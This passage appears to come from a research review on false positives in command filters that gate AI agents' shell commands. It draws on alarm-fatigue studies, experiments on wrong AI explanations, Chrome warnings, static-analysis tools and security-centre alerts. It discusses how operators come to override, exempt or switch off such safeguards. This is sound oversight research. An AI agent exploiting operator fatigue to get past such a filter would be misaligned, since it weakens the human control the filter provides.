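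The study is also limited because it compared existing centres, which may differ in more than their false alert rates, and because none of them had alerts as imprecise as a command filter's might be. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of these alerts were a nuisance. They based this on how long alerts lasted and how controllers responded, so their figure isn't directly comparable with the 45%. Even at 62%, more than a third of the alerts would be useful, so the absence of a cry-wolf effect at that level doesn't rule one out when only one flag in 13 is correct.

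### The missing experiment on command filters

No published experiment appears to have varied a command filter's false positive rate and measured how operators respond. Even the simpler claim that people review requests less closely as a session goes on is still open, and Wu and colleagues list it as a hypothesis for future studies.

The alarm experiments make it plausible that false positives weaken attention to correct flags, especially when the operator is busy or can't check the command. They aren't enough to predict how large the effect would be. Participants could ignore an alarm, but the experiments leave out the most serious response, which is for an operator tired of false positives to save a broad allow rule or switch the filter off.

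An experiment on command filters would have to vary the number of prompts separately from the share that are false. If one group sees five false positives and another sees 50, any difference in attention could come from the interruptions alone. A third group could see 50 prompts for commands that deserve a closer look. If that group stayed more attentive than the one with 50 false positives, then whether prompts are false would matter as well as how many there are. The dangerous command would have to appear at a random time, so that hasty operators don't see more prompts before it than careful ones.

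## Experiments and field data on wrong explanations

A false positive interrupts the operator even when the filter gives no reason. A false reason can do further harm, depending on whether the operator believes it and whether the command is dangerous.

| | Operator believes the false reason | Operator notices that it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless command | Looks for damage that never happened, or refuses the command and trusts the filter more than it deserves | Lets the command run, but may doubt the next reason even if it is true |
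| Dangerous command | Stops the command, but may then try to fix the wrong problem | May dismiss a correct block |

A false reason can also lead to the wrong override. Suppose a filter blocks `git commit -m "Explain why rm -rf is forbidden"` with the message "This command deletes files". An operator in a hurry might exempt file deletion from the filter, which would let real deletions through. An exception for commit message text would have been enough.

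Most experiments on wrong explanations use AI systems that give advice, such as which species a photograph shows. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023), a survey of open problems, distinguishes explanations that fail to support correct advice from those that persuade people to accept wrong advice, and suggests the second kind may be worse. For a command filter, the first kind may be worse, because an operator who dismisses a correct block may lose data, while one who accepts a wrong block usually loses some time.

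### Knowing why an aid makes mistakes

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) describes three studies in which students decided whether slides of terrain showed a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid gave its own answer. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids unless they knew why the aid might err. Knowing this made them trust the aid more and rely on it more, even when that trust was unwarranted.

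An operator who learns that a filter searches raw text would similarly understand why it blocks notes about forbidden commands. That understanding could preserve trust in a good filter after an odd mistake, but also in a filter whose flags are nearly all wrong.

The U.S. Army's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* describes a study that seems to conflict with the findings of Dzindolet and colleagues. Participants watched soldiers work with a robot that sometimes misunderstood the situation. Their trust in the robot depended mainly on its reliability, whether or not it shared the logic behind its decisions. But the robot always gave some reasons for its actions, so the study tested the value of extra detail. Dzindolet and colleagues explained why the aid might fail, which may do more to repair trust. Neither experiment tested how false reasons affect trust.

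### Random words as reasons

In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) compared bad reasons with good reasons and with no reasons, which helps show what a bad reason adds to a bad verdict. They had 286 people check tweets for offensive language. Each person labelled 15 tweets alone, then labelled the same tweets again with a system's verdicts on screen. The system's accuracy was 97%, 76% or 3%, depending on the group.

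Some groups saw a faithful explanation, which highlighted the four words that most influenced the verdict. Others saw four random words highlighted, or none. In the table, the first figure is the average trust score from a questionnaire. The figure in brackets is how often people switched from a correct answer to the system's wrong one, as a share of their chances to do so.

| System's accuracy | No explanation | Faithful explanation | Random words |
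|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3.0 (6%) | 2.7 (36%) | 2.7 (17%) |
| 76% | 2.6 (11%) | 2.6 (12%) | 2.2 (13%) |
| 3% | 2.0 (9%) | 1.9 (7%) | 2.0 (7%) |

Accuracy affected the trust scores more than the explanations did. Highlighting random words clearly reduced trust more than faithful explanations did only in the system with 76% accuracy. People distrusted the least accurate system regardless of which words it highlighted. A false reason may therefore have little effect on trust in a filter that operators already distrust, and a larger effect on trust in one that is right fairly often.

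The figures in brackets show that, with the most accurate system (97%), people accepted a wrong verdict far more often when they saw a faithful explanation than when they saw none, although they reported less trust. An accurate account of how a system reached a wrong verdict can apparently make the verdict more convincing. But the evidence is thin, because each group had only about 32 people and each person saw only about one wrong verdict. Papenmeier and colleagues also describe this measure as ambiguous.

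The random words carried some information. Given only those four words, the systems reached the same verdict as for the full tweet about three-quarters of the time. Highlighting an irrelevant word misrepresents how the system reached its verdict but doesn't make a false statement about the tweet, whereas "This command deletes files" is a false statement when the command is a commit.

### Factual errors in explanations

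Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested explanations that contained factual errors. Their 136 participants, 83 of whom they classed as experts, each identified 12 birds from photographs. For each bird, participants gave an answer, saw an AI's suggestion with an explanation, and then answered again. The suggestion was right for six birds and wrong for the other six, and half of the explanations in each set were incorrect.

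One group received explanations in words, for example that the bird had a yellow belly, a grey head and black stripes on its breast. An incorrect explanation described a feature that the suggested species doesn't have. The other group saw three pictures of supposedly similar birds. In an incorrect explanation, at least two of the pictures showed a species other than the one suggested.

| | Correct explanation | Incorrect explanation |
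|---|---|---|
| Non-experts' final accuracy, explanation in words | 48.8% | 42.9% |
| Non-experts' final accuracy, pictures | 49.3% | 36.7% |
| Experts who kept a correct answer against wrong advice, pictures | 29% | 57% |

Incorrect pictures hurt non-experts but helped experts resist wrong advice. Experts most likely noticed that the pictures often didn't match each other and took this as a sign that something was wrong. The same mismatch misled people when the advice was right. Non-experts whose first answer was wrong accepted correct advice 26 percentage points less often if the pictures were incorrect.

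Filter messages are in words, and errors in verbal explanations had much weaker effects than errors in pictures. For non-experts, an error in the wording reduced acceptance of correct advice by only three points, which could easily be chance. Perhaps few people noticed the errors, since a reader has to know the species to spot a wrong detail in a sentence, while anyone can see that three pictures show different birds.

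Morrison and colleagues also varied how confident the explanations sounded, from "definitely" to "might be", and found no effect on people's decisions. Cautious wording such as "can lose uncommitted changes" can keep a filter's message true, but this result gives no reason to expect operators to treat the command differently.

### Why the results conflict

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews conflicting studies on wrong explanations and trust. Some found that explanations raised trust even when they were incorrect, while others found that nonsensical ones reduced it. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites research in which people took the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence.

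*Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) suggests a way to reconcile these findings. A poor explanation for a wrong answer can expose the mistake, but one that looks credible can convince people that the answer is right. The effect would then depend on whether people notice the flaw, which fits the difference between experts and non-experts in the bird experiment.

Experience with AI seems to matter too. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) looked at cases where an AI's wrong suggestion differed from a person's first choice. When the suggestion came with a text explanation, people with no AI experience switched to it 73.3% of the time, compared with 36.9% for people with some experience.

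*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that people who were unsure whether they could solve a problem themselves were the most likely to accept a wrong answer with a short explanation. Explanations that gave points for and against the answer led to the best performance and the least misplaced trust. A filter could give both sides for `git reset --hard` with the message "Discards uncommitted edits. Harmless if there are none and the branch stays at the same commit." This wording is still accurate when the repository is clean, and it shows the operator what to check.

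*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied people answering questions together with an AI and found that explanations citing evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. This supports quoting the part of a command that the rule matched, although a quotation can't correct a false claim about what the command does.

False reasons may also prevent operators from learning what a filter blocks. In Baer and colleagues' own experiment, 200 people tried to predict how a simulated AI would classify a curve. A highlighted region was supposed to mark the part that determined the AI's decision, but in three of the four groups the researchers had shifted it partly off target. After 20 practice trials with feedback, the groups made these predictions without feedback:

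| Overlap between the highlight and the relevant part | Correct predictions | People who described the AI's rule correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50%, so people learned very little once 30% of the highlight was in the wrong place. The difference between fully correct highlights and 85% correct ones was inconclusive. Every explanation in a group was wrong by the same amount, whereas a filter may give many true reasons and a few completely false ones. The 70% level therefore can't serve as a target for the share of true messages.

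Wrong explanations can have lasting effects. The review describes an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues in which people classified architectural styles with an AI's help. Those who had received incorrect explanations did worse when they later worked alone. Similarly, an operator who repeatedly reads that the function `REPLACE()` is a write operation may come to believe it and avoid harmless queries.

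### Chrome's certificate warnings

Chrome's developers dealt with misleading reasons on a much larger scale. When a browser opens a secure connection, the website sends a certificate, which is a signed file that identifies the site. If the certificate fails a check, the browser can't confirm that it has reached the real site, so it displays a warning. The usual headline is "Your connection is not private", according to *Troubleshooting SSL/TLS Browser Errors and Warnings*. The warning is meant to alert people to attacks on the connection.

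Many certificate errors occur without an attack. If a site's certificate is valid from 1 September and a laptop's clock is still set to June, the browser treats the certificate as not yet valid. Its warning suggests an attacker, but the cause is the clock. Login pages on hotel and airport networks cause a similar problem, because the network intercepts the connection and sends its own certificate, which doesn't match the site the user wanted.

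Acer, Stark and colleagues (2017), in *Where the Wild Warnings Are*, studied 361 million error reports that volunteers' browsers sent to Google between April 2016 and March 2017. Security experts examined more than 2,000 reports by hand, then wrote rules to find the causes of the rest. For example:

- If Google's web crawler had met the same error on the site within the past 30 days, the rules blamed the site.
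- If the crawler hadn't, and a certificate that the browser considered out of date was valid by Google's clock, they blamed the user's clock.
- If a certificate with the wrong name came from a known supplier of network login pages, they blamed the login page.

The rules found at least one cause for 62.8% of reports. About half of these errors came from websites and half from users' computers or networks. Wrong clocks appeared in 33.5% of the reports from Windows. Network login pages accounted for 0.9% to 5.5% of reports, depending on the operating system, but the true share was probably higher because networks with login pages often block the reports. Attackers can block reports too, so the data can't establish how rare attacks were.

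Adrienne Porter Felt, a member of Chrome's security team and a co-author of the study, once thought SSL warnings had only two causes, website mistakes and real attacks. The slides for Felt's *Improving SSL warnings* contrast that view with a much longer list that includes clocks, login pages, antivirus software and school networks. People who write filter messages can also assume too few causes.

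### What Chrome's new messages achieved

Chrome's developers made four kinds of changes, which they expected to replace about 25% of certificate warnings. Only two used messages that named the cause, telling people that their clock was wrong or that they needed to log in to the network. The other two avoided the warning. On Android, Chrome began downloading certificates that a site had failed to send. It also redirected people when the certificate was valid for the same address with "www" added or removed.

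Acer and colleagues don't say how much of the 25% came from the two messages. The clock message alone could have covered about 32% of warnings on Windows, if clock errors still caused 33.5% of them and Chrome recognised 96% of those errors, as it did in a trial of an improved clock check. The share would be much smaller on other systems, where wrong clocks were less common.

The clock message seems to have helped people fix the problem. They corrected their clock before leaving the warning in 53% of reports with that message, compared with 3.9% of clock errors that produced the generic warning. But the comparison wasn't randomised. Chrome's original check missed 32% of clock errors, and the clocks it caught tended to be further off, which people may notice more easily. The clock message also blocked people from the site until they fixed the clock, while the generic warning often let them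 continue. Giving the true reason therefore can't be assumed to explain the whole difference.

More specific messages can also be wrong. Acer and colleagues checked 100 cases in which Chrome had reported a login page and found no such page in 34 of them. Home routers and company networks had interfered with Chrome's test. Anyone who followed Chrome's advice in those cases would have looked for a page that didn't exist. A filter that replaces "Blocked by safety rule" with a precise diagnosis could mislead in the same way.

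Chrome avoided this risk on Android by downloading certificates that sites had failed to send. These missing certificates caused about 36% of warnings before the change and 3% by August 2017. Similarly, a command filter could parse commit messages and heredocs correctly instead of blocking them and having to explain why.

### How far the results apply to command filters

An operator can often check a filter's reason more easily than a browser user can check the reason for a warning. The command is on the screen, and anyone who knows the shell can see that `echo` only prints text. Few browser users can inspect a certificate, although they can look at their clock. Operators should therefore catch more false reasons about what a command contains or which program it runs. Claims about the command's effect are harder to check from the prompt alone.

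A command can be dangerous even when the filter's reason for flagging it is false. Suppose a filter flags 1,000 commands and 77 of them are dangerous, which is the precision calculated earlier for CARE when 0.1% of all commands are dangerous. If the reason is false for half of the harmless commands and a tenth of the dangerous ones (shares invented for illustration), about 462 harmless and eight dangerous commands come with a false reason. An operator who approves every command with a false reason will be right 98% of the time, so the habit would be hard to unlearn, but it will let through eight of the 77 dangerous commands that the filter caught.

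Operators also see far more prompts. Amazon's Kiro asked for approval of 15.8% of tool calls. An earlier study of network traffic, cited by Acer and colleagues, found a false warning rate of 1.54% for certificates. Tool calls and web connections are different units, but the gap suggests that operators have more chances to learn that a filter's reasons are unreliable, and less time to check each one. Participants in the tweet and bird experiments judged only 15 tweets or 12 birds, too few to show what happens after hundreds of false reasons.

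None of these experiments compared true and false reasons for blocked agent commands. Baer and colleagues identify three earlier experiments that directly varied the correctness of explanations, and these used birds, architectural styles and logic puzzles. Morrison and colleagues' design would suit commands well because it varies the verdict and the explanation separately. Operators would see harmless and dangerous commands that a filter had blocked, each with a true reason, a false reason or none. Researchers could measure how often operators let each command run, how long they spent checking it, and whether they changed a rule unrelated to the block.

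## Field studies of static analysis warnings

Static analysis tools look for faults in source code without running it. Like command filters, they have to judge from text what a program would do, so they raise false alarms. Since the early 2000s, software companies have observed how developers respond to these tools.

### How many false warnings people tolerate

In *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later*, Bessey, Block and colleagues (2010) describe what they learned from selling Coverity, an analyser with about 700 customers at the end of 2009. In their experience, when more than 30% of warnings are false, people ignore the tool and overlook the real bugs among its warnings. The company aimed for under 20% false warnings in its established checks, and it usually chose raising fewer false alarms over finding more bugs.

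These percentages are shares of warnings that are false, so they correspond to precisions of 70% and 80%. At the 7.7% precision calculated earlier for the command filter CARE, about 92% of flags are false, which is about three times the 30% at which Coverity's users lost patience.

The first few warnings matter most. Bessey and colleagues suggest that about three false ones at the start are enough for users to dismiss the tool. If errors are independent, the first three warnings would all be false for fewer than 1% of users of an analyser with 20% false warnings, but for almost 80% of users of a filter with 92% false flags. Obvious mistakes, such as blocking an `echo` command for supposedly deleting files, also do more harm than subtle ones because users conclude that the tool is stupid.

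The 30% figure comes from one company's experience, reported without counts or a comparison group, and developers elsewhere tolerate much higher false positive rates. In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied 433 warnings about advertising software at the Chinese company Tencent. Of these, 328 (76%) were false. The share was over 90% when it included records the researchers had excluded, many for lack of context. Tencent's developers still review every warning, and a second person checks each one that the first reviewer calls false. At about ten minutes per check, checking the 328 false warnings twice would have taken about 109 hours.

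Review is compulsory at Tencent, whereas Coverity had to win over customers who could stop using it. A 30% false positive rate is therefore not a fixed limit on what people will tolerate. The Tencent study didn't measure whether reviewers stay attentive when nine warnings in ten are false.

### Correct warnings that look false

Coverity's users typically labelled any warning that confused them as false. In one meeting, a programmer disputed a warning about code that wrote past the end of an array, a fixed-length list in memory. The programmer wrongly insisted that the language standard allowed writing one place past the end, and wouldn't be persuaded otherwise. Such mistakes can last because Coverity automatically reapplies users' labels when the same warning comes up in a later run. Users who mistake a correct warning for a false one also trust the tool less, which makes them more likely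 to reject the next complicated warning.

Google had a similar problem with a check it introduced in 2014, according to *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018). The check covered a function that inserts values into a sentence wherever it finds the placeholder `%s`. When programmers used a placeholder the function doesn't recognise, such as `%d`, the check correctly warned them that they had supplied too many values. About once a week, someone complained that the warning was wrong because the numbers of placeholders and values matched. The complaints stopped after the team changed the message to say that the function accepts only `%s`.

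The original message was true, but it left out the fact that would have corrected the programmer's misunderstanding. A command filter's message can fail in the same way. "This command can lose work" is true of `git reset --hard HEAD~5`, but "Removes the last five commits from this branch" would tell the operator what could be lost.

This wasn't an isolated case at Google. *Tricorder* (Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, 2015) reports that misread messages caused 75% of the bug reports developers filed against one analyser from the company's review tool. The team behind the analyser fixed these by rewording the message or linking to an explanation. This evidence is less controlled than the experiments with birds and tweets, and complaints are only a rough measure of belief, but the developers were professionals dealing with warnings about their own code.

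Rewording doesn't always work. For many years, Coverity left out checks for concurrency errors, which arise when parts of a program run at the same time and interfere with each other. The company could find these errors fairly easily but couldn't explain them to many users. It felt free to use far more elaborate analysis to suppress false warnings, because users wouldn't see those warnings or need them explained.

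### Why developers leave tools unused

For *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (2013), Johnson, Song and colleagues interviewed 20 people for 40 to 60 minutes each. Sixteen were professional developers at one large company, and four were graduate students with industry experience. All 20 thought static analysis tools were worthwhile, but most had complaints.

| Topic | People with something good to say | People with something bad to say |
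|---|---|---|
| Understanding the results | 10 | 19 |
| Adjusting the tool | 3 | 17 |
| Fit with the way they work | 7 | 15 |
| The tool's output, including false positives | 7 | 14 |
| Support for teamwork | 7 | 9 |

The most common complaint was that the results were hard to understand. Participants wanted to learn from each warning what was wrong, why it mattered and what to do instead. The 14 people who complained about output may not all have objected to false positives, because that category also includes complaints about the number and layout of warnings. Some participants said false positives would bother them less if the tool presented its results better.

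The interviewees were volunteers from a small group, and Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that their consent form or script may have hinted at the answers they expected. The interviews can identify reasons for avoiding a tool, but not how common each reason is among developers.

Many participants wanted to hide a particular warning temporarily. One hesitated to switch a warning off for fear of forgetting to turn it back on. That fear is reasonable. *Sifting the Noise* (2026) cites evidence that 50.8% of suppressions, which are instructions to hide a warning, no longer hide anything because the code has changed. These leftover suppressions can still hide a real vulnerability introduced later. Similarly, a forgotten allow rule in a command filter can let a harmful command through later.

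Google also found that personal settings could hide faults in its tools. Its C++ checker was running on Objective-C files, where its advice didn't apply, and Objective-C developers had hidden all of its results instead of reporting the fault. Once Sadowski and colleagues removed personal settings, they received bug reports and could repair the tool for everyone. They still let whole projects choose which optional checks to run.

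The same conflict applies to command filters. An operator who can't adjust a filter may switch it off, but one who adds an exception without reporting the problem leaves the faulty rule in place for everyone else. A filter could offer to send the rule's author a report whenever an operator saves an exception.

### Google's limit on unhelpful warnings

Google counts a warning that leads to no action as an "effective false positive", even if the warning is correct. In May 2009, hundreds of Google engineers spent a week on warnings from FindBugs, an analyser for Java programs. They reviewed 3,954 warnings, filed bug reports for 1,746 (44%) and fixed 640 (16%). The share of effective false positives was 84% if only a fix counts as action, but at most 56% if a bug report also counts.

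Tricorder, the platform that Sadowski and colleagues built later, posts warnings as comments while a colleague reviews a proposed change to the code. The reviewer can click "Please fix", the author can apply a suggested repair, and either can click "Not useful". For each analyser, the team calculates

not-useful rate = not useful / (not useful + please fix + apply fix)

where each term is a number of clicks. At 10% or more, the analyser goes on probation and its author has to show progress. Above 25%, the team may turn it off immediately. By 2018, the stated policy was to disable any analyser above 10% until its author had improved it. The team rarely had to remove one permanently, because authors usually withdrew or revised the noisiest parts. In 2014, the rate for all analysers together was typically around 5%.

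The formula behind this 5% leaves out every warning that nobody clicked on, so it doesn't mean that developers acted on 95% of warnings. Suppose developers see 100 warnings, ask for 20 fixes, click "Not useful" twice and do nothing about the other 78. The not-useful rate is 2 out of 22, or 9%, low enough to avoid probation, while 80% of the warnings are effective false positives. In practice the gap may be smaller, because developers often fix a fault in their own editor without clicking anything. Sadowski and colleagues call clicks an imperfect measure of quality but a good sign of annoyance.

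*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* says in a footnote that its first author chose the 10% limit "somewhat arbitrarily", though it later seemed to suit developers.

Amazon's researchers describe a related measure in *Long term static analysis rule quality monitoring using true negatives*. Companies commonly calculate a rule's fix rate, the share of its warnings that lead to a code change during the same review. If developers often ignore a rule, either many of its warnings are false or its messages don't tell them what to do. The fix rate alone can't show whether the rule or its message needs improving.

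The makers of a command filter could count how often operators override each rule, but that count would have the same weakness. They would get better information from two buttons, one labeled "This command is fine" and the other "This reason is wrong". Operators could also use the second button to report a misstated reason when the block itself was correct.

### The moment a warning appears

Facebook learned that developers may ignore a warning because of when it arrives. Its analyser, Infer, originally ran overnight on the company's entire Android app. The team checked the results, believed fewer than 20% were false, and assigned 20 to 30 to suitable developers, who fixed almost none. When Infer instead posted comments on new code during review, using the same analysis and with the same false positive rate, developers fixed more than 70% of the faults it reported.

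Facebook's developers said that an overnight warning interrupted their work and made them recall how unfamiliar or half-forgotten code worked. They also said the warning often concerned code unrelated to their current task, whereas during review they were already discussing the code in question.

Timing may not explain the whole difference, because the overnight run covered old code, while the review comments covered only faults that a new change had introduced. The old code probably had fewer serious faults left, since testing and review usually catch them before code is in use. Google calls this the "survivor effect". In a Google survey, developers said 74% of the issues flagged when they compiled new code were real problems, compared with 21% of those in code already checked in.

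A filter's prompt arrives when the agent proposes the command, so it is relevant to the agent's current task. But the operator may be working on something else and have to reconstruct what the agent is doing. The prompt then shares this disadvantage with Facebook's overnight warnings, even though it is about a new action.

### Language models that sort warnings

Companies now use language models to separate real faults from false warnings before a person sees them. Du and colleagues tested several methods on Tencent's 433 warnings, running each method with four models from 2024 and 2025. The ranges below run from the worst model to the best.

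| Method | False warnings removed | Real bugs kept |
|---|---|---|
| Simple instruction | 26–52% | 62–84% |
| Instruction with worked examples | 43–72% | 59–83% |
| Model combined with static analysis (LLM4PFA) | 94–98% | 75–88% |

In LLM4PFA, static analysis extracts the conditions under which the program would reach the suspected fault, and the language model then checks whether those conditions can all hold at once. With Claude Opus 4, this removed about 308 of the 328 false warnings but also about 13 of the 105 real bugs. Precision rose from 24% to 83%, which is better than Coverity's target. But the method kept only about 88% of real bugs, which falls short of the 90% Tencent expects, so Du and colleagues recommend using it to replace one of the two rounds of human review.

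They also report that the models' written explanations cut the time for checking a warning from about ten minutes to three, and that even explanations with errors helped people find the problem faster. This is rare evidence that an inaccurate reason can be useful, perhaps because it still directs the reader to the right part of the code. But a reviewer who believes a wrong explanation may also finish quickly, so the time saved is a poor measure of the quality of the decision.

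Tencent's success may not carry over to other software. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Deshapriya, Licorish and colleagues (2026) tested three models on four sets of warnings that they had labelled by hand, to avoid public examples that the models might have memorised. The best F1 score for recognising false warnings ranged from 0.52 on one set to 0.96 on another. Having models debate each other, or taking the most common of several answers, usually didn't help. Deshapriya and colleagues also point out that teams disagree about which warnings are false, so a tool that sorts warnings needs to know the team's standards.

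A language model can help filter warnings without making the final decision. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) describes Evident, a system in which a language model writes a small program that supplies the missing context for a warning. A conventional analyser then checks whether the fault can occur in that program. In a test on 200 warnings about Android device drivers, 40 of which were real bugs, Evident removed between 78 and 102 of the 160 false warnings, depending on the model, and lost none of the bugs. Every model dismissed some real bugs when it made the decision itself. Because the test included only 40 bugs, Evident's true loss rate could still be as high as 7%.

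Another approach is to repair the rules that produce the false warnings. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (2026) studied the ten noisiest rules in a set that the analyser CodeQL uses to find security faults in Java programs. The refined rules removed 409 of 500 false positives and kept seven of eight true positives. With a sample of only eight, the actual rate of losing true positives could be anywhere from almost zero to about half.

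Language models seem to be sceptical of false alarms when they can check them. In a controlled experiment, *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) found that models reviewing code disputed false alarms far more often than false assurances that the code was safe.

### Why a blocked command is different

A developer can read a code warning an hour later or ignore it, and the program will still run. A blocked command, however, stops the agent immediately, and the agent may stay stopped if nobody is watching. The closest equivalent in static analysis is a check that prevents a program from compiling. Google accepts up to 10% effective false positives in code review comments, but none in checks that break the build.

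Before Google lets a new check block anyone's work, it runs the check on its entire codebase and corrects every fault it finds. The author of a filter could run a new rule on a log of past commands and read the matches, which would quickly reveal false positives such as commit messages and notes that mention a forbidden command. But Google also restricts these blocking checks to problems it can detect reliably, and leaves many serious ones for code review. A command filter can't leave its warnings for a later review, because a warning after `rm` has deleted a folder comes too late.

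A developer can ignore a false warning with little consequence, and the check remains active for the next change. But an operator who ignores a command filter's prompt leaves the agent waiting, so the easiest way to continue the work is to approve the command or save an exception. Field studies of static analysis may therefore underestimate how strongly false positives push operators to override the filter.

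A command filter also cannot simply adopt Google's limit. Users of Amazon's Kiro approved about 97% of its prompts, so a rule that removed every check with more than 10% unwanted flags would probably remove most of Kiro's checks. Some of those checks may be worth keeping, since reading a prompt takes far less time than redoing a day's lost work. Facebook also takes severity into account, accepting more false positives from checks for security and privacy faults than from checks for crashes. But such checks help only if the operator is still reading prompts when a dangerous command arrives, and Coverity's users tended to stop paying attention once too many warnings were false.

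## Field studies of intrusion alerts

Many organisations have a security operations centre, a team of analysts who read security warnings all day, looking for signs of attack on the organisation's computers and network. Many of these warnings come from intrusion detection software which, like a command filter, compares text with a list of rules.

### From a rule to an alert

*Ruling the Rules* (Vermeer, van Eeten and Gañán, 2022) describes how an intrusion detection rule works. The rule's header specifies which network traffic to check and what to do about a match, such as raising an alert or discarding the data. The rest describes what to look for, often a string of characters, and can include notes about the threat. For example, a rule might raise the alert "possible SQL injection" when a request to a website contains the words "drop table". SQL injection is an attack that hides database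 commands in ordinary input, such as text in a web form, and `DROP TABLE` is the SQL command that deletes a table.

The software sends its alerts to a central system, which also collects logs and can combine several alerts into one alarm. An analyst then checks, for example, whether the activity is still going on and which programs were running on the machine. The investigation may depend on facts that no log contains. In one case, analysts spent time on a large flow of data from a customer to another company before learning that the customer had just bought that company.

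### The meaning of "99% false positives"

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 security staff and interviewed 21 at seven centres, most of them in the UK. The figure in the title is one interviewee's estimate of the share of alarms that are false. For a command filter, this would be a precision of 1%, not a false positive rate of 99%. Survey estimates varied widely. One respondent found a real threat in one of every 100 alerts, and another in 50 of every 200.

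Earlier interviews by Kokulu and colleagues found that centre staff didn't see false positives as a major problem. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the term is too vague, because analysts distinguish between false alarms, where the reported event never happened, and benign triggers, where the event did happen but the organisation has a legitimate reason for it. For example, some rules flag outdated versions of Java. Many companies knowingly keep old versions, so these rules produce large numbers of correct alerts that nobody acts on.

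Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that benign triggers make up most of the 99%. This rests on the analysts' impressions, since nobody counted the alarms.

The same distinction applies to commands. Blocking the `echo` command that prints a warning about `rm -rf` is a false alarm, while flagging `rm -rf dist/` is a benign trigger if the operator asked for a clean build. Better parsing would prevent only the false alarm.

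One analyst had a customer who sold a piece of furniture called a "drop table", and every sale set off the SQL injection alarm. Alahmadi and colleagues discuss this case alongside benign triggers, but by their definition it is a false alarm, since the text contained no SQL command. The analyst couldn't switch the rule off because it also covered real attacks.

Analysts also complained about the reasons given for alarms. Commercial tools often give a one-sentence description and keep the rule secret. One analyst couldn't have "really high respect" for an alarm without knowing why it fired, so a missing reason may add to the cry-wolf effect even when the alarm is correct. Another wanted to see the matched text and a little of what followed it, because it was hard to confirm an attack without them.

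People don't always give good reasons for their own verdicts either. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a security operations centre real alarms from their own workplace. The employees classified 83% of the cases correctly but rarely gave a correct justification. If the people who approve AI agents' commands are similar, asking them for their reasons would be an unreliable way to find faulty rules.

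### What set off 14 million alerts

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues counted alerts at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a research centre at the University of Illinois with a security team of nine. The centre's network monitor raised about 25,000 alerts a day between December 2020 and July 2022.

| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
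| Successful attacks | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attacks | 3,948,645 | 27.4% |
| Benign triggers | 7,057,012 | 48.9% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.7% |

The monitor's precision depends on what counts as a true positive. If only successful attacks count, it is 0.01%, which is as low as one would expect from Axelsson's base-rate argument. It is at least 27% if failed attacks also count, and at least 76% if every correct match counts.

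The 0.01% also depends heavily on one of the three successful attacks in this period, which produced 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts. Without that attack, the share would have been about one in a million.

Three causes account for most of the benign triggers. Security testers brought in by the centre set off 2.7 million alerts, 2.6 million were mainly notices that the monitor's own logging had failed, and 1.4 million came from outside organisations' websites that the centre hosted for joint projects. The logging notices were not warnings of an attack, and excluding them would lower the share of benign triggers to about 38%.

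The testers' scans are the closest parallel to a clean-up that an operator requested. They look like an attacker's scans but are harmless because the centre arranged them. Yang and colleagues went through every category of alert with two of the centre's analysts to identify such cases. Even the team's own records were incomplete. The source that made "attack attempts" on the most days (573) was a scanner that a team member had set up as a test and never documented.

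The study has no separate count of false alarms. Some are probably among the unknown alerts, so the figures can't show how often the rules flagged harmless activity. The centre's network is unusually open to outside researchers, and a company behind a strict firewall might get a different mix of alerts.

### Tuning, suppressing and retiring rules

A small number of rules can cause most of the alerts. *Ruling the Rules* covers a security company that monitored hundreds of customer networks with about 130,000 rules. The rules produced 62 million alerts over nine years. 672 of them, or 0.5%, caused 80% of the alerts, and 85% never matched anything. Analysts considered 1.2% of the alerts worth investigating, and 0.3% involved a significant risk.

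Only 89 of the 672 noisiest rules contributed to an investigation. The company could have silenced the other 583 without missing any incident it investigated, but it couldn't have known this in advance. Some of the alerts that nobody investigated may also have been real attacks.

The usual fix for false positives is to make the rule more specific. In a sample of 50 changes to the company's own rules, 36% narrowed a rule and 10% broadened one. Rules that had caused at least one false positive incident received about twice as many changes as rules with only true positives. A narrower rule interrupts people less but may miss variants of the same threat.

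Analysts have more reason to narrow rules than to broaden them, because a false positive takes up their time straight away while a missed attack may never come to light. For *Alert Alchemy*, Vermeer, Kadenko and colleagues (2023) interviewed 17 people who write or manage rules at nine organisations. All 17 judged rules by how many alerts they raised, and 16 mentioned false positives. Only three named missed attacks as a main concern.

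Analysts can't easily tune rules they buy, because the supplier's next update overwrites their changes. They usually have to keep the rule as it is or switch it off. One analyst said the flood of alerts from a supplier's new rule "broke everything". The rule treated any use of an outdated file-sharing protocol as malicious, but many companies still used the protocol legitimately.

During such a flood, staff may manually suppress a rule's alerts, which also hides any real attacks the rule detects. The data in *Ruling the Rules* don't show which purchased rules staff had suppressed, so a rule that appears to raise few alerts may have been suppressed.

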